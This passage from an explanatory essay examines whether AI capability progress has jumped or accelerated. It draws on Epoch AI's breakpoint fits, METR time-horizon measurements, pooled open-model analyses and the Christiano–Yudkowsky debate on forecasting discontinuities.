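where θ is the model's ability, *b* the difficulty of the question and *a* how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. In this invented example, every question on a new benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.4:

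| Ability | Expected score |
|---:|---:|
| 135 | 0.2% |
| 140 | 1.8% |
| 145 | 11.9% |
| 150 | 50.0% |
| 155 | 88.1% |
| 160 | 98.2% |

Ability rises by five points with each model, but the score rises by 38 points between the third model and the fourth. Measured against a straight line through the first and third scores, that rise equals about 6.5 steps of progress. An exponential trend fits the early scores better and gives no jump, and AI Impacts favors exponential trends in unclear cases. This precaution fails if the benchmark has too few questions to distinguish 0.2% from 1.8%, or if nobody ran the older models on it. AI Impacts won't count a point as a jump unless there are at least two earlier points.

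### The acceleration of 2024

Epoch AI looked for a change in the pace of progress across 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It kept the 17 that set a new record on the index and fitted two connected straight lines to their scores. Of the 5,000 dates it tried for the point where the lines join, 8 April 2024 gave the smallest squared errors. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. This is an increase of 85%, which Epoch AI's summary gives as about 90%.

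Epoch AI repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to see how much the result depended on particular models. Two lines scored better than one in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on how heavily the comparison penalised the extra complexity. The 90% interval for the speed-up ran from a factor of 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for its date ran from March 2023 to August 2024.

OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, just after that interval ends. The dating therefore suggests that the acceleration began without reasoning models, but the estimated date would be too early if scores jumped in late 2024. Two lines that have to meet can't represent a one-off jump, so the second line would have to start climbing earlier to reach the higher scores.

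Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) removes this restriction. It compares eight kinds of curve on four measures, most with data from 2023 onwards. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the earlier models, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added a data point and repeated the test. On the capabilities index, the mathematics index and METR's time horizons, two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast.

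Several smoothly accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a growth rate. Because the reasoning models are also the newer ones, a gradual acceleration is hard to tell apart from a switch between two lines in such a short series. In its work on the index, Epoch AI also acknowledges that a single breakpoint is a simplification.

Newer data show no second break so far. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, 17 points above GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. That is a rate of 16 points a year, close to the rate after April 2024. The model is therefore roughly on trend on this broader index, although ARC Prize called it a step-function change because of its ARC-AGI-3 results.

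### What else changed in 2024

Epoch AI lists three changes from the few months when reasoning models appeared: developers used more computation to produce each answer, relied more on reinforcement learning after pre-training, and trained models to write out their reasoning. Since the same models usually had all three, the trend can't show how much each change contributed.

Progress on Epoch AI's fourth measure, WeirdML V2, did not speed up. The benchmark gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and a single straight line fitted the results best. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not aimed their reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. It also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a break. The three measures that did accelerate focus heavily on mathematics and programming,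 where a program can check the answers. Acceleration in these areas would be expected if reinforcement learning was responsible, but progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

The size of the acceleration also depends on the scale. The forum post *General capability* compares the capabilities index to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in ability as going from 85 to 100. Assumptions in the statistical model fix the distance between two scores, so "twice as fast" means twice as many points a year. The post adds that existing models influence which benchmarks people use, which could affect the trend. This criticism makes the exact factor doubtful, but it casts less doubt on the finding that the trend changed, because METR's time horizons use a different unit and also accelerated.

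AI systems that help with AI research could accelerate progress further. According to the website Globaia, METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had about doubled, but METR also conceded that the public had to rely on its judgement more than was ideal. That doubling would be too late to explain the change in 2024.

No clear effect of the Transformer or mixture-of-experts routing is visible in these series. Epoch AI's data begin in December 2021, when the leading language models were already Transformers. Google's GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model from that month, scored 109, five points more than DeepMind's dense Gopher from a few days earlier. But GLaM's uncertainty interval runs from 89 to 116, and many leading developers have since kept their architectures secret, so the index can't show how much routing contributed.

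### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks these systems can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, each model attempts every task about eight times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which this curve crosses 50%.

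The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours, and all involved software or research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizons have doubled every seven months since 2019, possibly speeding up to every four months in 2024. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* points out that the evidence for that acceleration initially rested on only six data points.

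In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed faulty ones. It gave these doubling times:

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The first period includes the last, so these figures understate the contrast between the years before 2024 and those after. METR revised its calculations in March 2026, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. A 20% cut at the end of a two-year trend would lengthen a doubling time of 89 days only to about 93. Other estimates of the doubling time are longer. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months, using METR's stricter 80% horizon, the task length at which a model is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

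Epoch AI also applied its two-line method to METR's older results. It found a smaller speed-up of 40%, starting in October 2024. The first reasoning model had been released just before then, so this date fits reasoning models better than April does.

Comparing DeepSeek's V3 and R1 leaves less uncertainty about causes, because DeepSeek built R1 from V3. On METR's older tasks, V3 had a time horizon of about 18 minutes and R1 about 27. At the long-run doubling time of seven months, that gain would take almost four months, but R1 came out less than a month after V3. However, the intervals are wide and overlap heavily (9 to 34 minutes for V3 and 13 to 51 for R1), so the real gain could be far larger or close to nothing.

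The forum post on Time Horizon 1.1 predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable part of developers' compute. Until then, developers can increase the compute they spend on reinforcement learning much faster than their total compute. If that is right, part of the acceleration is a one-off gain spread over a few years. The capabilities index showed no slowdown up to September 2026.

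METR's series can't settle whether the innovations show up in the long-run trend, because its tasks are no longer hard enough to measure the best models reliably. Its 2026 tracker lists an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When a model solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data on where its success rate falls to 50%, so the estimate depends on extrapolation. Estimates were already imprecise on the older tasks, where Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 4.8 hours, with an interval from 1.8 to 20 hours. That range covers three and a half doublings, or more than a year of progress at four months per doubling. A new model could make a real jump of that size without METR being able to confirm it, and a few lucky successes on long tasks could be mistaken for one.

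### Thousands of open models

Epoch AI fitted its trend only to record-setting models, mostly from a few companies. Sun and Wang's 2025 analysis instead pooled thousands of open models, from the best to the worst, and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. Berti and colleagues report that scores often rose and fell in waves as models got larger. Gains became unpredictable above roughly 7 billion parameters on the easier benchmarks and 84 billion on the harder ones. On three of the harder benchmarks, including one in competition mathematics, scores declined beyond that point.

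An earlier version, *Comprehensive Reassessment of Large-Scale Evaluation Outcomes in LLMs* (Sun, Wang and Søgaard, 2024), analysed 1,186 of these models on the first six benchmarks. It fitted a flexible curve for the logarithm of the score against the logarithm of the number of parameters. Each architecture could have its own overall level, but in the main analysis all shared the curve's shape.

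That design can hide a jump. Suppose five model families each go from 5% to 80% on a task in a single step, the first at 3 billion parameters and the others at 7, 13, 30 and 70 billion. The average across families is 5% at 1 billion parameters and 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80% at the five larger sizes. Every family jumps, but the average rises by only 15 points at each step. Fitting a separate level for each family doesn't help, because the families jump at different sizes.

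The sample also contains few of the models in which researchers had reported jumps. Four fifths of the models had fewer than 13 billion parameters, and 54% used the Llama architecture. In addition, 63% were fine-tuned versions of existing models, so they are not independent tests of what happens as models grow. The data are from January 2024, before reasoning models.

Even so, one of the six curves, MMLU, starts flat. Sun and colleagues argue that none of these abilities emerges suddenly, but they report that MMLU scores did not rise until models reached about 1.3 billion parameters. This fits Du and colleagues' finding that MMLU scores stay at chance until the training loss is low enough. The curve on GSM8K, the benchmark that made chain-of-thought prompting well known, was largely straight.

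Epoch AI's trend has a different limitation. It follows only the models that set records, so it misses a jump at one company if another company is already ahead. DeepSeek's R1 scored 139.3 on the capabilities index in January 2025, but it is not in the trend because o1 had reached 142.3 a month earlier.

### Christiano and Yudkowsky on forecasting

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers on the risks of advanced AI, have long disagreed about how much warning such trends give. Christiano argued that important innovations usually follow weaker versions of the same idea. The first version is too crude to matter much, but people improve it, and by the time it has a large effect, the overall trend already includes its earlier gains. On this view, progress can be very fast and still look continuous.

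Yudkowsky objected that a smooth loss curve cannot be used to predict when a particular ability will arrive. A forecaster may know next year's loss quite accurately and still have no idea what a model with that loss can do. According to *Will there be a discontinuity in AI capabilities?*, he also cited an example from evolution, the apparently abrupt gap in capabilities between chimpanzees and humans.

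The essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* distinguishes discontinuous progress from progress that is merely fast. This distinction removes part of the disagreement between Christiano and Yudkowsky. Christiano's argument is about the size of each step on a broad measure, while Yudkowsky's is about predicting specific abilities, so the same innovation can support both arguments.

The Transformer mostly fits Christiano's account. Translation systems had used attention for three years before Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence, and the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew gradually with compute. But no one in 2017 could have used its smooth loss curve to predict at what size a model would learn to add three-digit numbers, which is the kind of gap in knowledge that Yudkowsky had in mind.

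Chain-of-thought prompting is harder to reconcile with Christiano's view. It had a forerunner in the scratchpads of 2021, but the prompt more than tripled the largest PaLM's score on GSM8K without changing a single parameter. That gain could not have appeared in the model's loss curve, because prompting changed neither the finished model nor its training loss. Users can discover an ability like this long after a model's release, so a forecast based on what the model does today may already be too low.

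Reasoning models had an obvious forerunner in chain-of-thought prompting, and the step to o1 equalled only about a year of progress on the earlier trend. That supports Christiano on the size of the jump. The change in slope matters more for forecasting. A forecaster in May 2024 who extended Gemini 1.5 Pro's score at 8.3 points a year, the rate Epoch AI later estimated for the period before the break, would have predicted a record of about 151 for September 2026. The actual record was 167, a difference of almost two years of progress at the old rate. Most of that error built up gradually after o1. Epoch AI's best fit uses two lines, but the forecaster could not have drawn the second, because there were no public reasoning models before September 2024.
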